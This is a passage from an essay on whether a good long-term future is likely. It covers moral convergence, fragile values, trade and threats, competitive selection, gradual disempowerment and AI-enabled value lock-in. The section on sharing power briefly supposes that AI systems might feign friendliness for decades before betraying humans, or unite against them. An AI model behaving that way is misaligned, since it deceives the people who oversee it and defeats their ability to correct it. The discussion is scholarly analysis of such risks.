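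Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), also by Moorhouse and MacAskill, asks whether people would aim at it. In the best case, convergence would be *widespread*, *accurate* and *motivational*, meaning that most people with power would come to hold the correct view of what makes a future good and would want to act on it. It would then hardly matter who was in charge, because even a global dictator would eventually work out what is good and bring it about. A surprising number of readers of early drafts believed this.

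Convergence requires people who want to do what is best, *whatever it turns out to be*, and who change course when they find out. Alice lacks this motive if she helps the poor because she believes that this is best, but would carry on helping them even if she learned that something else would be better.

The case for optimism starts from how much people already agree. Nearly everyone values health, wealth and freedom, and many moral disputes are really about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences.

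Moorhouse and MacAskill answer that people agree about health and wealth largely because these are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty of both, they must decide what to use them for. One person may want a life of pure bliss and another a life in which they get what they want, and advanced technology would let each pursue their ideal much further than is possible today. The two lives might have almost nothing in common.

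Some of today's agreement also comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president, under intense pressure from the US government, received a revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of it.

Hardly anyone has reflected for very long, either. Two people who start from the same spot and each walk ten metres will still be close together, but after a hundred miles they may not be. If reflection is like a random walk, the expected distance between two people grows with the square root of time, so a hundred times as much thinking would leave them ten times as far apart. But a random walk has no destination, and people disagree about whether reflection has one. If good arguments pull everyone even weakly towards the same conclusions, the gap will eventually stop growing.

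Moral progress is another reason for hope. Over the last few centuries, prevailing views on slavery, democracy and the status of women have improved, and perhaps whatever improved them will keep working. Forethought gives several reasons for doubt. We would think values had improved whichever way they had changed, because we hold the values that resulted. If liberal values spread because they helped industrial economies grow, they may not last once human labour has no economic value. Forethought also mentions a study, which it had not checked, that found Western countries and the rest of the world have grown further apart over the last forty years on questions such as divorce and homosexuality.

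The most convincing reason to doubt that our descendants would come to want what is good is that much past moral progress came from people who stood up for themselves. Enslaved people, workers and women could argue, strike and march. Humans kill about 200 million chickens a day, and chickens can do none of these things. Nor can people who don't exist yet, and engineers could design digital minds that never complained. If the remaining moral problems mostly concern beings like these, protest by the victims won't solve them.

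### Would better advice help?

Advanced AI might remove many of the obstacles to agreement. It could correct factual errors, point out bad reasoning and offer arguments that no human would think of. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compared our most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, because they are barely able to do philosophy at all. With AI advisers built for philosophy, people might settle questions that no one has settled so far.

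But advice helps only those who want it. Politicians choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to carry out their plans, not whether the plans are fundamentally wrong. Forethought expects people to use AI in much the same way. Suppose you are buying your partner a birthday present, and you suspect that after a million years of moral reflection you would spend the money on strangers instead. Most people would still buy the present. Your wiser self could explain the reasoning, but an argument that takes a million years to appreciate may not move you today. The essay compares such an explanation to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest.

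As people get vastly richer, even a slight concern for others might eventually lead them to spend most of their money helping people, because a second yacht adds less to their life than the first, while helping a second stranger does as much good as helping the first. So far there is little sign of this. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would bring in $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or roughly 6 per cent of that income. Some selfish desires might also never be satisfied, such as wanting to own more galaxies than a rival or to fill them with copies of oneself. The argument does give some reason to expect more altruism, but altruists can be wrong about what is good.

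Moorhouse and MacAskill's main argument is about what morality is. If moral realism is true, the correct view would probably seem very strange to most people, because nothing guarantees that it resembles what they already want. They might learn it and not care, just as people can believe they ought to give more to charity and not do it. If moral beliefs always motivate people to some extent, they might instead prefer not to learn it.

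If moral realism is false, each person's standard of what is good is something like what they would want after reflecting in the way they prefer. In that case, there is little reason to expect everyone to end up with the same one. Even if two people both became classical utilitarians, they would still have to agree on which of a vast range of possible experiences was best, and on which kinds of brain or computer could produce it most efficiently.

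This creates a problem for people who trust humans, but not AI systems, to find the good. Something would have to lead billions of very different humans to the same precise view without leading other kinds of mind there. Shared human nature seems too vague to do that. If strong arguments or the nature of good experiences lead humans to that view, they should lead many AI systems and aliens to it too. Forethought therefore thinks it more likely that either hardly anyone converges or many kinds of mind do. This reasoning assumes that only a very narrow range of values is good enough. If values only need to be roughly right, shared human nature might be enough.

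### Trading with people who want something else

A good future may not require most people to care about the good, because those who do can bargain with those who don't. A multimillionaire who wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait can buy most of them with a tiny share of the world's wealth, since most collectors would rather have the money. People can also trade for moral reasons. If Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, Bob can agree to start recycling if Annie stops littering, and both will think the world is better.

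Forethought thinks trade between groups with different values is the most likely route to a future at least half as good as the best. A majority that wanted common-sense utopia could keep the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to a minority of total utilitarians, and each group would get almost everything it wanted. Groups could also share the same resources. If one cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom, they might create people who are both very happy and very wise. And if most people cared only slightly about whether digital minds were treated well, a minority who cared a lot could trade for better treatment.

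Trade works much less well between groups that each want as much of the universe as possible for their own specific purpose. Similar views can make this worse, because two people who want to fill the galaxies with worship of different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. When groups can gain little from trade, the good gets roughly the share of resources that its supporters started with. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that altruists are about ten times as common among people with such unlimited desires as in the whole population. So if one person in a thousand were an altruist of the right kind, altruists would make up about 1 per cent of those competing for distant galaxies, and most of the value would be lost by the altruists' standards.

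Trade also needs suitable political institutions. If only a few people hold power, the correct view may have no supporters among them. Under simple majority rule, the majority could ban something it cares little about, even if a minority considers it the most valuable thing in the world.

### Threats

If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat many of them unless he pays her. If Bob gives in, he loses resources that he would have used well. If he refuses and Alice carries out her threat, the animals suffer. Either way, he would probably prefer a world without Alice. People with good values may be especially vulnerable, because they care about more things that others can threaten and are less willing to make threats themselves.

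Carrying out even a few threats could do enormous damage if bad things count for more than good ones. MacAskill tentatively estimates that bads such as suffering deserve four to ten times as much weight as goods such as happiness. Suppose the right figure is ten and a given amount of resources produces equal amounts of either. A future that spent 1 per cent of its resources on carrying out threats and the rest on good things would be worth 0.99 − 0.10 = 0.89. If the share were 10 per cent, it would be worth 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, which is worse than extinction.

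Laws might prevent such threats, but Forethought isn't sure that every group would accept laws that reliably did so, or that those laws would last. Forethought also admits that it hasn't studied threats closely. Very few people have written publicly about them, partly because spreading knowledge of the subject could make threats more likely.

MacAskill estimates that, given survival, the expected value of the future is 5 to 10 per cent of what it could be. In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, he put it below 1 per cent. Even the higher estimate is a guess, but it implies that humans who survive and keep control would on average miss out on at least nine-tenths of the possible value.

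### An even deeper atheism

Disagreement between humans is more alarming if value is so fragile that slightly wrong values would ruin the future. Carlsmith (2024), in *An even deeper atheism*, asks who, on that view, isn't as bad as an AI that turns everything into paperclips. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Two sets of values can agree in everyday cases but come apart when someone very powerful pursues either of them to the limit.
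2. So a very powerful agent whose values differed even slightly from yours would create a future that was nearly worthless to you.
3. Other people's values differ at least slightly from yours.
4. So nearly everyone else, given enough power, would create a future that was nearly worthless to you.

To illustrate the first step, Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. The lines share a track for several stops, so at first it doesn't matter which train you take, but then one goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs. Similarly, stealing from the poor is wrong under almost every moral theory. But Alexander suggests that following utilitarianism to its limit would mean filling the universe with rats on heroin, and following religious morality to its limit would mean singing hymns forever in giant cubes of semi-precious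 stone.

As for the third step, some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with a future that repeats one perfect experience, or one in which everyone lives inside a machine that simulates a happy life. Yudkowsky uses both as examples of how to destroy nearly all value. Utilitarians might also split into factions with slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure, and each faction would consider the others' galaxies wasted. Even you might read a book or fall in love and never have quite the same values again, so the only safe dictator would be you at this exact moment.

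Carlsmith calls this a deeper atheism than Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky has no faith that nature or AI will be good, but he has some faith in human hearts, whereas the deeper atheist trusts nobody else. Neither Carlsmith nor Yudkowsky accepts the conclusion. Anyone who rejects it has to say which step of the argument is wrong, and whether that step is also wrong for AI systems.

### Are values really that fragile?

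The second step is probably too strong. A footnote to *An even deeper atheism* quotes the AI researcher Katja Grace, who compares values to faces. One could call faces fragile, because a face with no nose doesn't look like a normal face at all. Yet AI systems that learn to generate faces from examples almost never leave out the nose. The comparison is limited because these systems imitate typical faces, and a system that searched for the most face-like image possible might produce something nobody would recognise as a face. So how fragile values are depends partly on how hard their owner optimises for them.

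Carlsmith thinks a great many humans would do far better than paperclips, even with absolute power. He dislikes experience machines but would much prefer them to paperclips. If a future that only roughly matches our values can be that much better than paperclips, then most other people's values are much less alarming, and so are the values of an AI that learned ours imperfectly. Someone who accepts a looser standard for humans has to explain why AI should still meet a strict one.

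One could also deny the third step by saying that humans would agree after enough reflection. Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has properly defended, and the arguments against convergence count against it too.

Someone who accepted the whole argument might decide to grab as much power as possible. Forethought argues against this with a rough calculation. Suppose you have a billionth of the world's power and spend your life increasing it a hundredfold. If nobody else would ever share your values, you might raise the value of the future by about a millionth of what it would be if you had all the power. But if many kinds of mind could converge on the same values, you could probably do more good by making survival or flourishing slightly more likely. So even someone unsure whether minds converge has reason to act as if they do.

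### The record of sharing power

The deeper atheist also imagines one agent taking over and remaking the whole universe. Humans have never all had the same values, but they have mostly not had to find out what their neighbours would do with absolute power. Europe's Catholics and Protestants never settled their disagreement about salvation, but after long wars they mostly learned to live in the same countries. Carlsmith points to the checks and balances that make this possible, and suggests that the alignment problem is partly about the balance of power.

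A commenter added that not everyone with different values is a threat. If they were, population growth would be bad for you, because each new person reduces your share of power. But few people would expect to be better off on an Earth with 800 million people than on one with 8 billion. The commenter thought that adding billions of AI systems might not make humans worse off either, as long as the systems weren't warlike and didn't unite against humans.

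Carlsmith, in *Being nicer than Clippy* (Clippy is a nickname for the paperclip-making AI), imagines a sect of kind, law-abiding people whose only oddity is that they spend their money on paperclips. A liberal society would leave them alone, as it does stamp collectors. Carlsmith thinks this tolerance is part of human values. Decent people give some weight to what others want, even when they find it pointless, though not when it involves torturing anyone. A future run by such people could contain many ways of life, and it could avoid being terrible even if nobody had exactly the right values.

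Sharing power doesn't guarantee a good result. A world divided between AI systems that make staples and AI systems that make drawing pins would have a balance of power but be nearly worthless. Carlsmith concludes that protecting goodness requires some power, but not all of it.

Human history may also be a poor guide to a world with advanced AI. In the comments on Carlsmith's essay, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes pointed out that a human who wants allies has to be charming, cooperative or generous, whereas an AI can make copies of itself. Very few humans can pretend to be friendly for decades and then betray everyone, but future AI systems might be much more patient. New weapons could also make borders and property impossible to defend. In that case, the habits that have kept people with different values at peace would stop working, for humans as well as AI systems.

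Another commenter, the computer engineer Wei Dai, thought humans should keep control for now because that would keep their options open. Carlsmith replied that a small group of programmers could use the same argument to justify taking all the power, thinking carefully, and sharing it with the rest of humanity later if that turned out to be right.

Dai answered that nobody else would trust them to do so, which would invite conflict, and that many seemingly idealistic people had refused to give up power once they had it. Small groups that try to solve morality alone also tend to become overconfident or get stuck. Dai thought humanity as a whole was arguably the only group known to make sustained philosophical progress. This is a good reason to include all of humanity in the discussion, but it isn't a reason to exclude AI systems that could improve it.

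## How could goodness be lost while descendants remain in charge?

Goodness could disappear from the world even if humans and their descendants keep control of it and most of them start out with decent values. People who care about little besides growth might gradually come to own nearly everything. Values and institutions might slowly change in ways that nobody chose. Or a government might fix its values permanently before anyone noticed what was wrong with them. The lineage account would count all of these futures as successes because descendants would still be in control.

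### A rich society with nobody in it

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, argues that past progress gives us little reason to expect more. Evolution has produced creatures with minds, and culture has given billions of them longer and freer lives. But if life had died out early on 99.9 per cent of the planets where it began, everyone able to think about the question would still live on a planet where it survived. Even if progress was nearly inevitable until now, whatever drove it may not last.

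Bostrom imagines a society of emulations, or computer copies of human brains. An emulation can rent an arithmetic program instead of doing its own accounts, and later rent other programs to find the right words and make its personal decisions. Some emulations prefer to do these things themselves, like people who knit their own cardigans, but they are less efficient and slowly lose out. In the end, the economy might consist of specialised programs trading with one another, none of them conscious. It could be immensely rich, but nobody would be there to benefit. Bostrom doesn't mind machines replacing biological humans, but he objects to replacing them with machines that aren't conscious.

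In a milder version, the workers stay conscious but never joke, dance or fall in love, because these things take time away from work. Humans have time for such pleasures partly because, as Yudkowsky noted, hardly anyone sets out to spread their genes. Human children also take years to grow up, so for two centuries economies have grown faster than populations and average incomes have risen. An emulation could copy itself at once, and a population of them might double within days. No economy could keep up, so incomes would fall until they barely paid for survival.

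Bostrom doubts that art and play would survive as ways of showing off, as the peacock's tail has. Lenders already trust bank statements more than expensive watches as evidence of wealth, and inspectors might one day be able to check a mind's abilities directly. He argues that nobody has good grounds for ruling out either future, though he doesn't predict them.

### Can good values copy the winners?

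In a talk in San Francisco in July 2025, Carlsmith separated several worries that people often conflate. One is that humans won't be able to compete as workers. He thinks this is true in the long run but not decisive, because the worker, the values that direct the work and what those values protect can all be different. Parents can hire a guard for their children without being good at fighting, and people might similarly own AI systems that compete on their behalf.

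It may also cost more to build an AI that pursues good aims than one that pursues something easy to measure, such as clicks. Carlsmith sets this aside by assuming that technical alignment succeeds. Rivals could still waste resources in an arms race or a race to settle space. But everyone in such a race would rather slow down, so they have a reason to make a deal.

He finds it harder to see what to do if good values are themselves a competitive disadvantage. Christiano's "strategy-stealing assumption" is, roughly, that they aren't. A utilitarian competing with a paperclip-maker can build the same factories and fight the same wars, and needs to act differently only at the end, by making happy minds instead of paperclips.

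Carlsmith's counterexample is a "locust", an agent that wants only to grow and consume as fast as possible. Suppose burning up a whole galaxy would get an agent to the next one 1 per cent faster. The locust would burn it, but a utilitarian or a paperclip-maker wouldn't, since both want the galaxy for something. The locust also can't be part of a deal to stop the burning, because it wants the burning itself.

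Good values can also handicap people in less exotic ways. Decent people may refuse to lie or steal. The most competitive strategy may involve a lot of suffering, and only some competitors will object to that. People who care about fragile biological humans have to defend them, and people who stop to think may be slower than those who don't. Parents who don't care what their descendants value save the effort of passing values on.

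Carlsmith admits that he chooses the rival, which makes the assumption easy to refute. Showing that goodness will lose would require showing that such rivals are likely to appear. There is also no single scale of competitiveness, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land.

A world of locusts might not be as bleak as it sounds, either. Locusts would have to be intelligent to build spaceships and solve new problems, and consciousness may come with any mind that can model itself. Their world could also be as varied as a rainforest. Kindness to the weak seems less likely to survive, because it is hard to see how it would help growth. Carlsmith thinks the chance of a terrible result is high enough that nobody should let this kind of competition run unchecked.

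An audience member objected that competition often rewards goodness, since firms compete to give people what they want. Carlsmith answered that markets serve customers in proportion to their money. Two unconscious AIs, one that wants staples and one that wants paperclips, could trade profitably without doing anyone any good.

### How fast would selection work?

A simple model shows how much a small difference in growth can matter. Suppose a faction that cares only about growth starts with 1 per cent of all resources, and its holdings grow faster than everyone else's by *g* a year. If *s* is its share after *t* years, then

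*s* / (1 − *s*) = (1/99) × e^(*gt*)

The faction owns half of everything when the left side equals 1, which happens after ln 99 / *g* years, or about 4.6 / *g*.

| Growth advantage per year | Years to reach half, starting at 1% | Starting at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 46 | 92 |
| 1 percentage point | 460 | 920 |
| 0.1 percentage points | 4,600 | 9,200 |

The starting share matters surprisingly little. A faction a hundred times smaller needs only about twice as long.

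Spending on ordinary pleasures could create such a gap. Suppose investments return 5 per cent a year. The faction reinvests everything, while everyone else spends a tenth of their income on music, holidays and looking after the old, so their wealth grows at 4.5 per cent. Their share falls from 99 per cent to half in about 920 years. If they also reinvested everything, they would keep their 99 per cent but give up all of that spending. That sacrifice is worth making only if they will eventually be able to stop saving safely.

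Human populations already show something similar. According to Hanson's *Our Big Oops*, insular religious groups such as the Amish and the Haredim have been doubling every twenty years, about as fast as Christianity grew for three centuries in the Roman Empire. At that rate, a group of half a million would match a static world population of 8 billion in about 280 years. But groups rarely grow that fast for so long, and their children may leave the group.

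Growth also runs into physical limits. At 3 per cent a year, an economy would grow about a millionfold in 460 years and by a factor of about 10⁶⁰ in 4,600 years, but the Earth contains only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. So if everyone is growing quickly, growth will stop before an advantage of 0.1 percentage points makes much difference. After that, the faction can gain only by taking what others own.

### What would stop it?

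Selection for growth loses much of its force once every resource has an owner who can keep it. But much then depends on who owns what. Almost everything in space is still unclaimed, and the Sun gives off about a billion times more energy than reaches the Earth. In *how to make the future better*, MacAskill warns that a country or company with a temporary lead in technology could use the solar system's resources to outgrow all its rivals without using force. He therefore suggests we might want to delay settling space. Bostrom similarly points out that good people could keep everything they started with and still be outcompeted if fast growers took all the rest.

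Owners can keep their property if defence is much easier than attack. Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, gives the example of the Andaman Islanders, some of whom still live as hunter-gatherers. Farmers displaced hunter-gatherers from good land on the major continents, but for thousands of years they had no ships that could reach the most remote islands. The distances between stars might protect people in the same way. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk estimated an 80 per cent or so chance that defenders will have the advantage in space, and concluded that ignoring locusts altogether would lose only about a fifth of the future's expected value. But the most efficient structures in space may be large and hard to move, which would make them easy to hit.

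Agreements can work without a government to enforce them. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey divided their waters into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each boat moved along one spot a day, so everyone got a turn at the best places, and the fishers enforced the rules themselves. Assadi thinks technology might make larger agreements possible, for example if rival states could build robots together that enforced their treaties. But the robots would be hard to trust. In a 2015 contest, programmers had to write honest-looking software for checking that a state had dismantled its nuclear weapons. The winning program could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead, so a state could have got credit for destroying fakes.

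### Changes that nobody chose

Competition can also push the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen, which Assadi calls an *evolutionary future*. Such a future doesn't have to be bad. Garfinkel gives farming as an example of a change that nobody decided on. It spread because farmed land fed more people, which helped farmers win fights over territory.

Competition seems weaker today. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although it is generally safer, and rivals haven't overrun them as a result. Assadi suspects this is temporary. People are now rich enough to afford costly habits, and technology changes too quickly for any one way of life to win out. If growth and invention eventually stop, there will be enough time for selection to make one way of life dominant.

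He argues that only a world government, strong agreements between many parties or a strong advantage for defenders could prevent an evolutionary future. If so, the probability of that future is at least the chance that all three are missing. Someone who gives each an even chance, assuming the others have failed, should put the probability at one in eight or higher. To get below 1 per cent, they would have to be about 80 per cent sure of each. These estimates are minimums because a world government might fail to use its power. But the probability could be lower if the future could turn out as people wish without any of the three.

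Hanson has the opposite worry, that selection on culture has become too weak. He compares culture to a car that stays on the road only if the driver can see and steer well enough for its speed. Three hundred years ago there were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures. They changed slowly, and when one picked up harmful habits, famine or war destroyed it and its neighbours took over. Today a single elite culture sets norms for most of the world, activists change those norms quickly, and cultures rarely die. Hanson expects norms to drift away from what keeps a society going. He sees falling birth rates as the clearest sign, and thinks that population and the economy may soon peak and innovation may stop.

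Hanson's argument, though, is about what lasts, not what is good. He lists more leisure and democracy and less war and dominance among the likely effects of this drift, and most people would call those changes progress. He answers that habits which die out can't achieve anything in the long run. That is a good reason to help good values survive, but not to adopt whichever values spread best. He concedes that reviving poverty, war and disease would obviously do severe harm. A reply to him, *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, suggests that people who want to preserve something specific, such as the search for truth, could build monasteries, as earlier societies did.

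If selection returned at full strength, it might not restore values we would recognise. In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson predicts that with enough further evolution, our descendants will know that they simply want more descendants. A mind that pursued reproduction directly, rather than through many separate desires, would cope better when circumstances changed. This future would fully satisfy the lineage account, since descendants would be in charge and would want only more descendants.

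Hanson partly changed his mind in *More On Evolved Values*. He compares the conscious mind to a press secretary, whose job is to make a good impression and attract allies. Such a mind would do better to profess ideals than to say it wants to reproduce, so the values that evolved minds *declared* might be closer to ours than he had thought. This is more reassuring if they would also act on those ideals, which they might have to do if others could watch them closely enough to catch hypocrites.

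### Institutions that stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a more immediate kind of drift. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people to work, pay taxes and pass on ideas. If AI fills these roles better and more cheaply, the systems will no longer need people, and people will find it harder to steer them.

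In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and about 60 per cent of national income goes to workers. Firms make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because firms need their labour. A state that depends on its citizens has to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. It also can't treat them too badly, because its soldiers and police might refuse to obey. If machines did those jobs, they might not refuse. Harmful ideologies have also had a limit, because an ideology that destroyed its followers would have nobody left to spread it, but AI systems could keep spreading one that was fatal to humans.

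Parliaments might still meet and citizens still vote, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law says, until human decisions made very little difference. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative* disempowerment, in which people are comfortable but have a shrinking share of influence, from *absolute* disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. As an example of relative disempowerment, they point to Indigenous cultures in North America, some of which produce more elaborate art than ever but have little power over the countries around them. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses might outbid people for land and energy.

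The process might begin before AI systems work alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people working with AI assistants could outcompete people working without them, even if their work expressed values that people wouldn't have expressed on their own.

The best evidence that states behave differently when they don't need their citizens comes from countries that depend on oil revenue. Kulveit and colleagues note that citizens who pay little tax tend to be less involved in politics, while rulers can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. But Norway also has a lot of oil and remains a democracy. It was one before it found the oil, and it still taxes its citizens. So strong institutions may survive a windfall if they are in place beforehand, although Norway has always needed its people's work.

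Using one system to keep another in check can create a new dependence. For example, a government could tax AI companies to support everyone who had lost a job. *Position* (2026) recommends passing a "token tax", a tax on AI use, before governments lose the incentive to look after their citizens. But a government funded this way would live off AI revenue, much as some governments live off oil revenue, and would need very little from the citizens who depended on it for their income. Kulveit and colleagues call this a shifted burden, because people would have protected themselves from the economy by relying more on the state.

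How far the process would go is also in doubt. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that disempowerment is permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of regaining influence. Citizens who could still win an election and take back decisions from machines would be in a bad but not hopeless position. Competition could discourage them from doing so, because a country that went back to slower human officials might fall behind its neighbours.

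On the value account, losing influence is bad only if the results are bad. Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" to mean that a system gives people what they want, and they explicitly leave aside whether that is just. An economy that ignored human wishes might in principle treat animals and digital minds better than ours does, but they describe nothing that would push it to do so. Humans would lose the bargaining power with which workers and women won their rights, and could end up in much the same position as the animals they now farm.

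### Keeping the same aims for a million years

Values could drift, but AI could also stop them from changing. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI able to do any human job would make it possible to build an institution that pursued the same aims for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They do not claim that this is likely.

Regimes that wanted to last for ever have always failed so far. Foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after twelve years. Leaders die, and their heirs disagree with them. New inventions favour new ideas, as the printing press helped Protestantism. Sometimes the army changes sides. A world government would have no foreign enemies, and its AI officials wouldn't age, or mutiny if they were truly loyal. With enough AI officials, it could stay ahead of any small group that used a new invention.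 Leaders' deaths may have mattered less than expected, though, since an analysis by Anders Sandberg found that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer without ageing.

An institution also has to preserve an understanding of its purpose. Written records help, but we can't ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think about genetic engineering. With AI, an institution could store whole minds that understood its purpose and consult them about new cases.

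Copying would protect these minds from damage. Suppose each stored copy of a piece of information has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, a majority of three copies will be wrong about 0.03 per cent of the time, and a majority of nine about once in 80 million. Copying doesn't help against a flaw that all the copies share, or a disaster that destroys them all at once.

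Even a perfectly stored mind could change as it learned, so the institution could restart an old copy for each important decision, explain the situation and ask what to do. It could brief several copies differently and let them argue, or regularly reset its ordinary AI workers to a version it had tested. If some line of thought kept leading its AI systems to question its founding principles, it could forbid that line of thought, which at the extreme would mean ending philosophy.

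All of this depends on people learning to give AI systems lasting goals, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. The three authors are most confident that a society could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, since it could stop developing. They think it more likely than not that, without alien interference, a society could stay stable for a trillion years.

No one would have to plan for eternity, either. AI could speed up technological and political change so much that leaders would want far more stability just to get through their own lifetimes, and making that stability last longer might then take little extra effort. Small risks also add up. If society has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of entering a state it can't leave, it has about a 63 per cent chance of doing so within a thousand years and over 99 per cent within five thousand. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*,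 MacAskill argues that other events could also fix the future's course, such as the first immortal people and the design of new kinds of beings. He isn't very confident that these events will happen, but he thinks they are fairly likely within our lifetimes.

Lock-in can protect good things as well as bad ones. Most people would welcome a permanent ban on slavery, and a society might have to make some of its rules permanent to stop a tyrant from locking in worse ones.

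### The power that stops selection

Bostrom considers how a society could protect joy and consciousness from competitors who lack them. Preventing such competitors from arising wouldn't be enough, because some people alive today would gladly copy themselves and give up leisure to get ahead. Stopping anyone from ever becoming like that would require banning nearly all change. He prefers to change incentives, for example by taxing the renting of mental functions and subsidising whole, conscious minds. But a single country that did this would fall behind countries that didn't, so he concludes that only a *singleton*, a world order with one final decision-maker, could control evolution. It might be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, an AI, or even a shared moral code that people reliably enforced.

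To succeed, a singleton would have to watch who created new minds, prevent rivals from growing strong, and keep doing so indefinitely. The stable institution in *AGI and Lock-in* needs nearly the same powers, because it has to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a competing power or leaving for unclaimed parts of space. So a world government set up to protect kindness could also make its founders' mistakes permanent. Bostrom himself warns that a singleton might increase the risk of a permanent global tyranny.

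The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, explains that such a tyranny could last because a world government could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and its subjects would have no freer country to compare it with. Hanson accepts that stopping evolution would require a strong government over the whole civilisation, but he thinks that government would probably rot, so he would rather let values evolve. He observes in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that MacAskill fears a stable AI regime and yet wants a central power strong enough to limit competition between values. Carlsmith thinks the best futures require some limits on competition, but he compares the more drastic limits to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children so that they couldn't overthrow him.

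The growth model gives some reason to fear lock-in more than selection, at least at first. A faction with a one-point advantage needs centuries to take over, whereas a government with loyal AI systems might make itself permanent within a lifetime. Digital minds are the main exception. If a group of them doubled every ten days while everyone else's numbers stayed the same, it would go from 1 per cent of the population to half in about 66 days. Rules about copying minds and claiming space may therefore be urgent, but enforcing them would take much less power than supervising everyone's values. Christiano has similarly proposed separating deliberation from competition, so that people don't lose ground by stopping to think.

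Such rules could also expire unless the parties renewed them, so they would be harder to turn into permanent rule. If they lapsed for fifty years, a faction with a one-point advantage would grow only from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent. Its neighbours would have time to notice and agree on new rules, unless it had used those years to build weapons they couldn't stop.

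## What would a seed of goodness consist of?

Rules about copying minds and claiming space could give good values more time, but they don't identify which parts of present civilisation most need protecting. One way to find out is to imagine removing a part and leaving the rest alone. The part belongs to the seed of goodness if a good future would then become unlikely and the rest couldn't replace it. The ability to learn a language belongs in the seed because, if everyone lost it, nobody could teach it back to them. Dictionaries don't, because people would write new ones if every copy were destroyed.

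The test can mislead when two parts can each replace the other. A library and the scholars who know its contents would each seem dispensable, although losing both at once would be a disaster. The test can also mislead when a part might regrow, but so slowly that a bad government could make itself permanent first.

Six candidates seem worth testing:

- conscious experience
- evolved sentiments such as sympathy and a sense of fairness
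- the capacity to reason about values and revise them
- moral imagination, the ability to conceive of kinds of good that nobody has thought of before
- a stored record of culture
- institutions and living conditions that let dissent survive

### Feeling and sympathy

Conscious experience passes the test most easily. If our successors felt nothing, as in Bostrom's economy of unconscious programs, nobody would benefit from anything they achieved, and on most views little or nothing would be good. Consciousness might also be very hard to get back. Unconscious machines that had learned to talk like us might keep describing joys they didn't feel, and so never detect that anything was missing. Evolution could start again from microbes, but last time it took roughly three billion years to produce animals. But consciousness is a poor seed by itself, since mice are probably conscious and a good future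 won't develop from them any time soon.

Sympathy is harder to judge, because other species have some of it. Philip Kitcher's *Précis of The Ethical Project* (2012) describes a psychological altruist as an animal that adjusts its wishes to what it thinks others want, without expecting a later reward. Chimpanzees and bonobos couldn't live in their mixed groups without some altruism of this kind. But it often fails, for example when there is something tempting to grab, and then they need long bouts of grooming to make peace.

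If people lost all such feelings but kept their intelligence, selection would probably restore fairness between people who are useful to each other, as it might produce fairness among aliens. It would be less likely to restore care for those who can never repay it. Such care looks like part of the seed, unless a successor could get it from somewhere else, such as a firm belief that suffering is bad whoever feels it.

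### Ethics as a tool

Kitcher thinks people built the rest of ethics because their altruism was limited. Our ancestors lived in small bands that kept quarrelling. They learned to stop themselves from causing trouble, at first out of fear. Bands that added other motives, such as awe of unseen spirits and pride in belonging, were better at getting members to follow the rules. The earliest rules probably told people to share and not to start fights. Later, bands that wanted to trade had to extend some protection to outsiders. By 5,000 years ago, people were writing their rules down. Kitcher offers this only as an account of how ethics could have developed, because the Stone Age evidence is thin.

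Kitcher sees ethics as a social technology that improves in the way transport does. Cars let people travel faster but created a need for traffic signals, driving lessons and insurance. Each of these solves a problem, but transport isn't progressing towards a perfect vehicle. Similarly, rules that secured food and safety let people divide up work, and those with special skills came to want more than food and safety. Helping the talented to flourish can now conflict with looking after everyone equally. Kitcher would judge a moral change by the problems it solves, not by whether it brings us closer to a moral truth that already existed.

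Kitcher's main example is John Woolman, an eighteenth-century Quaker who spent most of his adult life opposing slavery. Woolman's employer once asked him to draw up a contract for the sale of an enslaved woman. He wrote it but felt uneasy, and in the following months he discussed his doubts with other Quakers and argued with people who defended slavery. His journal describes no sudden revelation. His unease proved nothing by itself, since thousands of others did similar things without feeling any, and the Puritan minister Cotton Mather even thought people had a duty to acquire slaves. Kitcher concludes that Woolman's great achievement was to start a conversation and keep it going.

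The theory is ambiguous about what ethics is for. If its purpose is to prevent trouble within a group, a society that terrorises its slaves into silence may be achieving that quite well. If its purpose is to make people respond to one another's needs, slavery is a plain failure, but it isn't clear why a method of keeping the peace should have acquired this more generous purpose. Kitcher argues that it is very hard to find a coherent way of continuing ethical discussion that ignores whole classes of people, but slave-owning societies lasted for thousands of years without needing one.

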